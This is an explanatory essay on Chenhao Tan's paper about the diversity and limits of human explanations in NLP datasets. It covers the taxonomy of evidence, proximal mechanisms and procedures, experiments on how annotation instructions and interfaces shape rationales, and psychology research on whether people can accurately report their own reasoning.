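# Chenhao Tan's "On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations"

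## The kinds of explanation that language datasets collect

In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, examines what researchers get when they ask people to explain their judgements about pieces of text. It is a short position paper with no experiment. Tan posted it in June 2021, and the published version appeared in July 2022 in the proceedings of NAACL, a leading conference in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for handling human language.

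Much of NLP depends on labelled data. A label is the answer that goes with an input, such as "positive" for an enthusiastic film review or "supported" for a claim that an encyclopedia article confirms. Annotators, people whom researchers pay or recruit, supply the labels, and a model learns from many such pairs to label new inputs. Since at least 2007, some researchers have also asked annotators why an input has its label. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of these explanations and found three uses for them. Some researchers use the explanations as extra supervision, hoping that a model will learn a task better if its training data show which words made a person call a review negative. Others use them to train models to explain their own outputs. Researchers also score a model's explanations by comparing them with what people wrote or marked for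 the same input, which treats the human explanation as the ground truth, or correct answer.

Wiegreffe and Marasović sort the datasets by the form of their explanations. Highlights are words, phrases or sentences that an annotator marks in the input. A highlight should be short but sufficient, meaning that a reader could arrive at the label from the marked words alone. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, with all the supporting text marked. Free-text explanations are sentences in the annotator's own words and can include facts from outside the input. Structured explanations are also in ordinary language, but annotators must follow set constraints when writing them. In WorldTree, a collection of elementary-school science questions, each explanation is a linked set of single-sentence facts, about six per question.

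*e-SNLI* (2018), by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, is by far the largest free-text collection in the review. Its task is natural language inference, in which the annotator decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Camburu and colleagues hired crowd workers to explain some 570,000 pairs that already had labels, collecting one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. Workers first highlighted the words they thought essential and then wrote a sentence using them. The dataset therefore has both highlights and free text for the same inputs, which makes it convenient for comparing the two.

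DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven datasets, including e-SNLI, into one benchmark with a public leaderboard. They kept the highlights, which they call rationales, and left out the free-text sentences. Models are scored partly on how well their rationales agree with those people gave. On one measure, a span the model picks counts as correct if its overlap with a human rationale is more than half of all the text the two cover together.

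Tan argues that this leaderboard depends on the unstated assumption that people can give valid explanations and that researchers can treat those explanations uniformly as ground truth. A valid explanation gives the reasoning by which a person reaches, or could reach, the correct label. The criticism is a little harsh on DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed calling the leaderboard a "results board", ranked no metric above the others, and tested separately whether a model had relied on the words it picked. Still, they report agreement with human rationales in much the same way for a film review as for a report on a medical trial, and Tan objects to that uniformity. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, a tutorial at the same 2022 conference, Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues, including Tan, called the use of human explanations as a gold standard intuitive but warned that human reasoning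 and model behaviour may not match.

### Mechanism, evidence and procedure

Tan sorts explanations into proximal mechanisms, evidence and procedures, based on what they convey rather than on their form, which is how Wiegreffe and Marasović sort them. The paper illustrates mechanism and evidence with an item from FEVER, a dataset in which annotators check claims against Wikipedia text. One sentence introduces *No Way Out* as the debut studio album of the rapper Puff Daddy. The next begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The claim to check is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the label is "supports".

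A proximal mechanism partly explains how the label follows from the input. In E1, the explanation Tan wrote for this item, "It" refers to *No Way Out* and "on July 1, 1997" gives the time of the release, so one can infer the claim. The mechanism is "proximal" because it leaves out more basic knowledge. E1 does not define a year or mention that 1997 is one, and it assumes the rules of logic.

Evidence is the part of the input that is relevant to the label, without an explanation of how it leads to the label. In the album example, the evidence (E2) is only the two sentences.

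A procedure is an explicit rule or series of steps that anyone could follow to reach the label. The example, E3, comes from a dataset by Braden Hancock and colleagues in which the task is to decide whether two people are married. The input is a news item about Tom Brady "and his wife Gisele Bündchen", and the explanation is "The words 'and his wife' are between person 1 and person 2." A programmer can turn E3 directly into a rule and run it over a million sentences, which, as Tan points out, would be hard to do with E1.

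These examples come from two different tasks, so they do not show one input explained in all three ways. A premise-hypothesis pair from Camburu and colleagues can be explained in all three. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis says that an adult walks away "empty-handed", and the label is contradiction.

The evidence would be "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Anyone who knows English can see why those words matter, but the highlights do not include the reason. The crowd worker's sentence gives it: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." This is a proximal mechanism, but it is also incomplete. The two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same adult at the same moment, which the worker did not mention. A procedure for the pair might be to answer "contradiction" if the premise has a form of "hold" or "carry" followed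 by an object and the hypothesis has "empty-handed". A program could apply this rule without any information about hands, but it would also answer "contradiction" for a man who holds a grudge, and the rule would not help anyone see why that answer was wrong.

### The source in psychology

Tan adapts the scheme from a review by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, *The structure and function of explanations* (2006). The scheme goes back to Aristotle's four kinds of answer to a why-question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates with a bronze statue. The material cause is the bronze. The formal cause is the statue's shape or, more generally, what it is to be a thing of that kind. The efficient cause is the source of the change, here the art of casting bronze. The final cause is the end the work serves, here the finished statue.

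In Tan's mapping, proximal mechanisms match the efficient cause, procedures are "related to" the formal cause, and evidence has no counterpart. Tan leaves out final and material causes as less relevant to NLP. A final cause for a label might be that somebody supplied it to train a classifier, which doesn't help a person wondering why a review counts as positive. The paper gives no example of a material cause.

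Neither match is close. An efficient cause brings something about, and nothing in E1 caused the album to come out in 1997. E1 gives grounds from which a reader can infer the label. Lombrozo mentions an older philosophical account in which an explanation is an argument that derives the thing to be explained from natural laws and particular conditions, and E1 looks more like a shortened argument of that sort. Explanations also need not be causal, and Lombrozo and Vasilyeva give mathematics as the standard exception in *Causal Explanation*. One could still match E1 to efficient cause by saying that it explains why the annotator chose "supports", since noticing what "It" refers to may well have caused that choice. But E1 would then be a report of the annotator's thinking, and that report could be false even if the argument in it is sound.

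The formal cause fits procedures no better. Lombrozo describes experiments by Prasada and Dillingham in which people found it natural to explain why something is crunchy by saying that it is a carrot, but not to explain why something has a radio by saying that it is a car. Participants judged the two properties equally common in their kinds, so frequency can't explain the difference. A formal explanation seems to need a property that belongs to what the thing is. E3 goes in the other direction, from a feature of the sentence to the label, and the feature is only a reliable sign of the label. For example, having one's name on one side of "and his wife" isn't what makes a person married. The three categories may still mark distinctions that researchers need, but the psychology of the four causes supports them less than the mapping suggests.

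### Whether evidence explains anything

Tan argues that marked words carry no information about how they lead to the label. "In other words, evidence alone does not *explain*," Tan writes. This view conflicts with that of Wiegreffe and Marasović, who define highlights as parts of the input that explain a prediction.

In *LiTEx*, Hong and colleagues (2025) give an example of this from e-SNLI. Two explanations rest on the same highlighted words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", and support the same label, but one annotator reasoned that people do not usually wear the two together and the other that one does not wear a tank top in Alaska. To see how common such differences are, Hong and colleagues sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, three per pair, into eight categories of reasoning, such as reasoning from word meanings or from everyday facts. For 613 of the pairs, or 61%, the explanations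 fell into more than one category. This means that people who agree on a label often reach it by different reasoning, which a dataset of highlights does not record. The 61% does not measure how often identical highlights conceal different reasoning, because the three annotators may also have highlighted different words, and a long explanation could count under several categories.

Annotators cannot explain some labels by highlighting words in the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a comment that attacks nobody. The absence of offensive content justifies the label "no attack", and an annotator can state that in a sentence.

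There is a respectable counterargument that evidence and mechanism differ only in how much the listener has to add. Part of it comes from Wiegreffe and Marasović themselves, who borrow the formula that "someone explains something to someone". If the definition includes the listener, then what counts as explaining depends on what the listener already knows. In Lombrozo's example, "lightning" is a good explanation of a forest fire, although the speaker doesn't mention oxygen or say that lightning can start fires. Pointing to "holds a stick" seems to work in the same way for anyone who knows what "empty-handed" means. A mechanism also relies on the listener for part of the link, since E1 omits that 1997 is a year.

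That seems right for two people talking, so Tan's sentence is too strong as a claim about conversation. It holds up better as a claim about datasets, because a model in training does not yet have the link and is meant to learn it. A human reader of the sweatshirt pair will supply some link but can't tell whether it was the annotator's. People also appear to treat explanation and evidence as different things. Lombrozo cites studies in which people who had to justify a claim tended to offer explanations over evidence, especially when evidence was sparse. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) sets a stricter standard than Tan does. It treats a record of how phrases in the two sentences relate in meaning as convenient for automatic scoring, but only a prerequisite for explaining an inference.

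### Procedures as instructions

Tan sets procedures apart by quoting the psychologist Frank Keil, who observes that a person can know how to use a cash machine or make an international phone call without understanding how either system works. Experiments by Keil and Leonid Rozenblit fit this distinction. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants rated how well they understood devices such as zippers and can openers, wrote out how the devices work, and then rated themselves again, usually lower. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms by more than their grasp of procedures such as cooking pasta. That gap would be hard to explain if the two were a single kind of knowledge. According to *Discriminant validity and interrelations of conceptual and procedural knowledge*, education researchers draw a similar line in mathematics between procedures, which prescribe the steps,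 and conceptual knowledge, which enables a student to explain why the steps work.

Tan still calls procedures powerful, particularly for relation extraction, the type of task in the marriage example. Tan adds that calling them instructions would connect researchers with existing work on machines that learn from instructions, including robots that take commands in ordinary language.

Procedure and mechanism are harder to tell apart than the cash machine example suggests. Tan acknowledges in an appendix that the difference "can be subtle" in question answering, and classes explanations as procedures if they aim to give step-by-step guides grounded directly in the input. The appendix lists R4C under mechanism, though its annotators described their reasoning towards an answer in steps, each a simple statement of fact. It lists StrategyQA, whose annotators wrote the steps needed to answer a question,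 under procedure. Tan probably separates the two because R4C's steps are facts, while StrategyQA's are things to find out. But to decide whether Aristotle used a laptop, the question in the StrategyQA paper's title, one finds out when Aristotle lived, when laptops first existed, and whether the two periods overlap, and these steps also explain why the answer is no.

The steps about Aristotle also apply to only one question, whereas E3 applies to any sentence with two names in it. "Procedure" therefore covers both a rule that applies to new inputs and a worked solution to a single input, and only the rule much resembles knowing which buttons to press. The sorting is uneven elsewhere too. Wiegreffe and Marasović flag four papers in which the collected explanations were parsed into formal expressions. Tan lists three under procedure and the fourth, by Wang and colleagues, under mechanism.

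### Sorting by content and sorting by form

The appendix allows a comparison of the two ways of sorting. The following counts show how many papers Tan lists under each heading.

| Form | Evidence | Proximal mechanism | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Free text | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Structured | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Both schemes group the highlight datasets the same way, so there Tan's category changes only the name and the claim about what the data can do. The content scheme is more useful in the other two rows. A researcher who pools free-text datasets because they share a format will mix rules like E3 with accounts like E1, and a model trained on the mixture will receive two kinds of explanation under one label.

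Anyone can check an explanation's form at a glance, but classifying its content takes judgement. In the appendix, Tan classifies whole datasets by what their makers set out to collect, so single explanations can fall short of their dataset's category, as when an e-SNLI worker merely repeats the hypothesis. Tan reports no test of whether two people would sort explanations into the three categories in the same way. Hong and colleagues ran such a test for their eight categories. Two annotators independently sorted 201 explanations and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.862, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

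Those eight categories in effect subdivide proximal mechanisms for a single task. Six cover reasoning from the text, and two cover knowledge of the world. Linking "It" to the album in E1 would count as coreference, one of the six. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies the same categories to two more inference datasets. People probably agree more easily on a scheme made for one task, while Tan's has to cover both film reviews and science exams.

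Tan argues that proximal mechanisms come closest to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation, but they are difficult to collect and may be difficult to use for training or scoring a model. Evidence reveals little about mechanism but may still be useful for both purposes. Tan therefore asks researchers to decide which they need, and to call marked text "evidence" or "rationale" instead of using "explanation" for everything. This would be a small change, since DeYoung and colleagues already describe rationales as supporting evidence. "Evidence" is the better of the two terms. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" to "rationale" because "rationale" implies a humanlike intent that an AI system may not have. "Evidence" does not have that implication, and people who build fact-checking datasets already use it.

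## How the question put to annotators shapes their explanations

Two datasets of highlights can contain answers to different questions. Tan considers asking annotators why an input has its label too open-ended to produce useful answers. Someone explaining why a film review is positive might list its adjectives, summarise the reviewer's argument or reply that the reviewer obviously had a good time. A researcher can't easily pool these answers or score a model against them. Researchers therefore ask something narrower, such as which words to highlight as expressions of praise. Tan calls this a proxy question.

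Tan offers only indirect evidence that the open question fails, and no experiment that shows it. Researchers who collect highlights rarely ask it. Those who collect free text more often ask some version of "why", but they usually add rules.

### Instructions that researchers have used

The main comparison is between two collections of reviews. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to justify a film review's positive label by highlighting "the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie". Cansu Sen and colleagues (2020) asked for "ALL" words that reflect the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Tan points out that the questions differ in how much annotators should highlight and in what the words must do, since recommending a film is not quite the same as expressing a feeling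 about it. Neither group asked for words that count against the label, although many reviews contain both praise and complaint and are labeled according to which outweighs the other.

The full guidelines from Zaidan and colleagues complicate the comparison. "Most important" applies only to positive reviews. For negative ones, annotators had to highlight words that would tell someone not to see the film. They were also told not to go out of their way to mark everything, and they could skim plot summaries, so they may never have considered some of the phrases they left unmarked.

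A short negative review shows how the two questions could lead to different rationales. The reviewer calls the film "the worst movie I have seen" and warns fans of an actor named Madsen, "don't be drawn into this like I was". The review ends by saying the film is "so bad" that one would watch it only if every other film on earth had been destroyed. An annotator who took the question about telling someone not to see the film literally would mark the warning to Madsen's fans. An annotator looking for words that reflect the sentiment could skip that warning, because it contains no word for a bad film, and mark "worst", "bad" and perhaps "destroyed".

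Samuel Carton and colleagues had 40 undergraduates highlight only the parts of online comments that they considered personal attacks, so annotators had nothing to mark when the label was "no attack". Tan concludes that researchers probably need special strategies for training or scoring models on such data. Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues, however, let people who judged whether a web page was relevant to a search state that the text had not helped them decide.

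Fact-checking datasets are more alike, because annotators usually select whole sentences. In FEVER, they asked themselves whether the selected sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe or reject the claim. Tan notes that people will interpret "strong" differently. David Wadden and colleagues asked whether one could "reasonably conclude" that a scientific claim was true or false, and had annotators drop any sentence that the others made unnecessary. Tan also writes that annotators for FEVER and for a dataset by Andreas Hanselowski and colleagues were asked almost the same question, but the paper's appendix doesn't really support this. It describes Hanselowski's workers as selecting the sentences that supported or refuted a claim, and mentions no test of whether those sentences would be enough.

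The rules for e-SNLI, the inference dataset, depended on the label. For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, while for neutral and contradictory pairs they had to justify only one element. They had to highlight at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair, but could highlight words only in the hypothesis of a neutral pair. Their written explanation then had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and include some others. Camburu and colleagues introduced these rules to improve quality, but the rules also created patterns in the data. For example, the highlights in neutral pairs leave out the premise because the interface required it, so they aren't evidence that people ignore the premise. The position of the highlights alone partly reveals the label.

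### Missing instructions

Tan could not find the exact question annotators were asked in 8 of the 18 papers with free-text explanations, or in 3 of the 5 papers on explicit step-by-step procedures. One of those three is the paper by Hancock and colleagues that supplied the "and his wife" rule, so it is unclear what prompted their annotators to write rules.

The figure of 8 in 18 somewhat overstates how often papers failed to report the question, because four of the eight never put a question to annotators. Two took their explanations from fact-checking websites and two generated them automatically. Without those four, the question is missing from 4 of 14 papers, which is still a lot given that reporting it takes only a paragraph.

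Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found that three of the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark have information about the workers but no detailed instructions, while the other four have instructions but little information about the workers. An undated Utrecht University table of rationale datasets has no instruction for 7 of its 29 entries.

### Testing the wording

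*Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), which Tan co-authored, tested whether such differences matter. In the study, 332 people recruited online labelled the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and selected words to support each label. In the first of three rounds, each participant received one of six instructions.

| Instruction | What participants had to select |
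|---|---|
| Baseline | The most important words and phrases that suggest the label |
| Generalize | As in the baseline, but only those that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews |
| Percentage | As in the baseline, aiming for 10% to 20% of the words |
| Percentage with counter | The same, with a running count on the screen |
| Adapted from Zaidan and colleagues | The most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see, or not to see, the film |
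| Adapted from Sen and colleagues | All words and phrases that would suggest the label |

The wording of the instruction made little difference to how many words participants selected, or which ones. Depending on the instruction, the median participant selected between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, and these differences were not statistically significant. Participants given the same instruction differed much more. Among those asked what would tell someone to see the film, a quarter selected under 8.8% of the words and another quarter over 18.2%. The six groups also favoured largely the same words. For any two instructions, the numbers of people who chose each word had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.95.

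The review about Madsen was one of the ten. In every group of 18 that had to support the negative label, at least 17 people marked "worst". Three to eight people in each group marked "don't", so under every instruction, only a minority chose the warning to Madsen's fans.

With groups of only 18, a real difference may not reach significance. The percentage instructions were also a weak test, because people given no target already selected about 12% of the words, which is within the target range.

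Participants agreed far more about labels than about rationales. Sullivan and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, as with Cohen's kappa. For labels, alpha was 1 on six of the ten reviews in every group and at least 0.8 on the other four. For rationales, the group averages in the first round were around 0.3.

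To illustrate an alpha of 0.3, suppose two people each select 10% of the words in a long review. If their choices were unrelated, they would differ on about 18% of the words (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). With an alpha of 0.3, they differ on 12.6%. They agree on the other 87%, but nearly all of those are words that neither selected. Each person shares only 37% of their selected words with the other.

This matters when comparing datasets, because they often have only about three annotators per text. When Sullivan and colleagues drew three participants at random from each group, the correlation between instructions fell to between 0.56 and 0.65. Two datasets with that few annotators per text would look quite different even if the wording of their instructions had no effect.

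### The interface and the unit

The third round kept the question about telling someone to see the film but no longer let participants select several words at once by dragging the cursor. They could still make the same selections by clicking on each word, but the median share selected fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. It was 4.5% in another group that also couldn't drag and was asked to select "words" instead of "words and phrases". Half of the people who could drag selected the whole of "worst movie I have seen", compared with three of 18 who could only click and one of 18 in the "words" group.

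These results suggest that Tan looked partly in the wrong place for the difference between the two review datasets. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators bolded phrases in an HTML editor, while Sen and colleagues' annotators clicked on single words. In the experiment, both groups could drag and had to select "words and phrases". This isolated the effect of the wording, but it removed a difference between the original annotation tasks that probably matters more.

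The third round also gives Tan some support. Sullivan and colleagues count the change from "words and phrases" to "words" as a change of task, but participants just saw a question that was two words shorter. Among people who could only click, the change raised the average alpha from 0.29 to 0.38 and the share of one-word selections from 46.8% to 71.0%.

In the second round, some participants also selected words that might suggest the label they had rejected. The median selections were between 3.5% and 4.8% of the words, which supports the point that reviews are often mixed and that the usual questions don't capture this. Agreement on these words was lower, with average alphas between 0.19 and 0.26. With two of the three instructions, over 70% of participants selected the same word for both labels at least once, for example by marking "not very interesting" as negative and "interesting" as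 positive.

Annotators took about 2.5 times as long to label a text and give a rationale for their label as to label it alone, and 3.8 times as long when they also gave words supporting the opposite label. Zaidan and colleagues had earlier found that giving rationales roughly doubled the time for three of their four annotators and multiplied it by about four and a half for the fourth. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that rationales are worth collecting only if they help as much as having 2.5 times as many labelled texts.

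### Definitions, examples and careless workers

Most of those instructions left people to decide what makes a word important. Chiang and Lee had crowd workers mark words in 100 sentences from film reviews and in 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense, with three workers for each item. Four of their seven instructions were vague, asking for words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more included examples of either a few isolated words or longer phrases. The last gave a definition, telling workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

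The four vague versions produced no clear pattern, as expected from the first experiment. With these versions, workers marked 29% to 38% of the words in the film sentences. The share dropped to 21% with the removal test and rose to 45% with the long examples. Workers also agreed most with each other under the removal test, while examples did not improve agreement. Most of the agreement results did not carry over to the common-sense questions, where workers already agreed more. Chiang and Lee suggest that they did so because those texts are shorter and because people share common sense more than taste in films.

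Giving annotators a definition therefore seems to change their explanations more than giving them a synonym, though not reliably. The "Generalize" instruction in the earlier experiment also gave people a test to apply, but they selected about as many words as everyone else.

Chiang and Lee then used the marks to score five methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a model's output. On the film sentences, Integrated Gradient came first under the removal test, with an agreement score of 0.47 against 0.42 for the next best. When compared with the marks from workers who had seen long examples, it scored 0.34, while two other methods scored 0.41. A researcher could therefore rank a different method first without changing the model or the methods, which is the danger Tan sees in treating human explanations as a uniform ground truth. However, the gaps are small, Chiang and Lee give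 no error margins, and on the common-sense questions the same two methods led under every instruction.

The choice of workers also affected the explanations. On the common-sense questions, about 17% of submissions from workers with approval rates above 80% marked no words, although the instructions warned that such submissions would be rejected. For workers with rates above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%, but some of them still marked only the first word or chose words apparently at random. Chiang and Lee eventually selected workers by hand before comparing instructions.

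### Publishing the guidelines

Tan asks all researchers who collect explanations to publish their detailed guidelines, so that others can see which question the annotators answered. He does not ask everyone to use the same question. In light of these experiments, the request looks right but too narrow, because readers also need to know who the annotators were and how they made their selections. Sullivan and colleagues encourage researchers to release their annotation interfaces, and have released their own.

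The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, now covers part of this with a question on whether a paper that used crowd workers or human participants includes the full instructions and, if applicable, screenshots. A "yes" doesn't always mean that the paper includes all of this material. In *A³Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand aggressive behaviour in videos, the researchers answered yes and referred to a section that describes the instructions. In *CineMME* (2026), another video benchmark, the researchers also answered yes but left out the screenshots in case they contained identifying information. The reason is understandable, but the drag experiment suggests that a screenshot may be more informative than the exact wording.

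### Noise or stable habits

An alpha of 0.3 could mean that annotators are careless, or that each consistently applies a different standard. Zaidan and colleagues found an early hint of the second explanation. Two paid students worked with the same guidelines and software, but one marked about five rationales per review and the other about ten.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such habits in data where the same four people had labelled and explained 500 pairs of sentences. They trained a classifier to tell who had written an explanation. Given one label and explanation, with the influence of the sentence pair reduced, it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Averaging would tend to cancel out random noise, but it made the differences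 between annotators clearer. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, while another chose "neutral" most often and used the most words like "might". The pattern was even stronger in a second dataset, on whether two questions are paraphrases.

This is good evidence of stable habits, but only for four people per dataset. It is weaker evidence about reasoning because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier could use a person's preferred labels and phrasing.

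Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had 21 people judge statements against a photo caption and later against the photo. The same five people judged both versions of each item. When they split three to two, their average confidence was still about 4.7 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed. People who were guessing would probably have reported lower confidence. One statement was that a dog playing with a football is happy. Two annotators accepted it because a playing dog is most likely happy, three thought one can't tell, and all five kept their labels when they saw the photo. Riedler and colleagues did not analyse whether individuals were consistent across items, so their data suggest sincere disagreement but don't show that it comes from habit.

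They also compared 850 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same person had explained their labels for two versions of an item. In 157 pairs, the person kept the label but gave a different reason, a change that labels alone would not reveal.

Riedler and colleagues collected these explanations by asking, "Why did you pick this label?" Tan considers a very similar question too open, but this one seems to have worked, since the team could tell for at least 805 of the 850 pairs whether the reason had changed. It probably helped that the annotators were briefed students and researchers, and that they were explaining their own choices, whereas the e-SNLI workers explained labels that other people had assigned. Proxy questions therefore look less necessary for free text than Tan suggests, at least with annotators like these. Tan's claim is more convincing for highlights, because annotators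 can't tell from "why?" which words to mark or how many.

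## Whether people can explain the labels they give

Clear instructions don't help an annotator who has no valid explanation to give, and Tan suspects that this problem is common. Tan argues that an annotator must be able to assign the correct label and must understand the matter well enough to say why it is correct. If the question is about a personal judgement, the annotator must also accurately report the thinking behind it. Even then, the annotator will leave steps out. Most of Tan's support comes from psychology experiments in which people judged things like stockings or college applicants, so it is worth checking how well each condition applies to labelling text.

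### Getting the label right

Tan borrows Lai and colleagues' distinction between emulation and discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as natural language inference, a model learns to imitate human judgement, and the labels usually come from people. In a discovery task, the labels come from events in the world, such as how popular a tweet became or whether a medical treatment worked. People may be bad at predicting these labels, and a model may find patterns that people have missed.

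The same subject can involve both kinds of task. Working out what a trial report says about a drug is emulation, because a careful reader can find the answer in the text. Predicting before the trial whether the drug will work is discovery. As Tan notes, most datasets of explanations are for emulation tasks, so annotators can usually get the label right. One exception is a dataset in which people explain their moves in a game, because players often choose poor moves.

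The condition is slightly too strict for discovery tasks. A seismologist can explain an earthquake by identifying the fault that slipped, even though nobody could have predicted the date. Someone who learns that a tweet spread widely might explain it by finding out that a celebrity shared it. The danger is that people who cannot predict an outcome may be able to give an equally plausible explanation for the opposite one.

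### From predicting to explaining

For the next condition, Tan relies on Wilson and Keil (1998), who rank prediction, understanding and theories by increasing depth and place explanation between understanding and theories. In Tan's example, most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Someone who can explain it could probably also predict what would happen if part of the engine were missing.

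Children show a similar gap. In *Explanation and Cognition*, Keil and Wilson write that three-year-olds can reliably predict how objects and people will behave. But when asked how something works, even five-year-olds most often say "because" and then restate what the thing does.

The car comparison fits most labelling poorly, though. A driver expects the car to start because it has started before, and has never needed to know how the engine works. A reader who decides that "holds a stick" contradicts "empty-handed" has to use the meanings of both phrases, and those meanings are most of the explanation. The comparison suits discovery tasks better, since an editor may learn from experience which headlines attract readers without knowing why.

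Tan also doubts that people can use a theory of morality to explain common sense, such as why one should not slap a stranger, but concedes that NLP researchers may not want such a theory. "It would hurt someone who has done nothing to you" seems a valid reason for most purposes. But Tan never settles how deep an explanation has to go, and almost anyone will fail if the standard is high enough.

If explaining takes more depth than labelling, explanations should get worse as items get harder. Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, looked for this effect in Winogrande, a set of puzzles in which the reader uses common sense to work out what a word refers to. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. People wrote general common-sense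 rules to explain the answers, and Saha and colleagues compared these with explanations from GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

On easy puzzles, GPT-3's explanations supported the answers well, but the human ones were more general. On hard puzzles, the human explanations were significantly better at supporting the answers as well as more general. Both got worse with difficulty, but the human ones declined much less. The comparison with GPT-3 is now mostly of historical interest, but the human result still matters for Tan's argument. It suggests a fairly mild problem, at least for puzzles like these.

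### Reports about one's own thinking

The classic evidence that people misreport their own thinking comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passersby in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

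Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a judgement by picking a cause that seems plausible, such as the knit or the weave, rather than by recalling how they made it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position just to avoid looking silly.

Tan's other main example is *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), in which people chose between Black and White candidates in hypothetical college admissions. Participants favoured the Black candidates but justified their decisions with information unrelated to race. Their levels of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified it. A second study found that people came up with these justifications while evaluating the candidates, not only afterwards.

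*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on race and gender in which people inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This allowed them to appear unbiased, even to themselves.

All these experiments are about why a person made a choice, but someone building a dataset often needs to know why a label is correct. Tan's idea of a valid explanation covers both.

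Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows how the two answers can differ. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, intending to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they gave reasons such as "Tide is the best-known detergent." That is a decent reason for thinking Tide a good answer, but it doesn't explain well why they thought of it. Similarly, the previous item in a batch could influence an annotator's label, even if the annotator then gives a sound argument for it.

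The evidence on introspection is therefore mainly relevant to why annotators chose a label. It hardly applies to the e-SNLI workers, who were explaining other people's labels. It matters more when the correct label depends on weighing evidence. An annotator who dislikes an actor might give too much weight to the complaints in a mixed review, label it negative and mark only those complaints. Every marked phrase would be relevant, but the label could still be wrong, and the explanation would not show that the annotator's dislike of the actor was the reason.

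Nisbett and Wilson also describe a case in which people's reports were accurate. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then judged her and reported how each detail had affected their judgements. Their reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 for her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be and 0.11 for how flexible she would be.

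Nisbett and Wilson attribute the difference to culture, which gives people clearer rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence. Observers who had read only a summary of each detail predicted its effect on the intelligence judgement just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even the accurate reports did not come from introspection. This is open to question because each correlation rests on only five details, and critics who reanalysed the data found signs that participants did have access to their own thinking.

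Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their theory is fairly reassuring about many labelling tasks. Everyone knows that "worst" counts against a film. If an annotator marks the word because of that shared knowledge rather than insight into their own mind, their explanation of why the label is correct is just as valid.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. In their model, people can report information they were paying attention to if it is still in short-term memory or if a specific question helps them retrieve it. They are less likely to report steps that practice has made automatic. If the information was never in memory, they have to guess.

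By this account, many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed required participants to report something they could not have remembered. The stocking experiment seems to fit, because one shopper's memory cannot contain a tendency that shows up only across many shoppers' choices. Ericsson and Simon also blame long delays between the judgement and the question. This is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson usually asked within seconds or minutes.

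Some of the evidence that Ericsson and Simon cite is closer to annotation. In one experiment, people sorted cards and explained each placement, and their reasons were consistent with the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. People could have invented reasons to fit what they had just done. That is less plausible in another experiment, where people stated a rule before placing each card and then placed it as they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is simpler than judging a film review, and people can follow a rule without knowing what led them to it.

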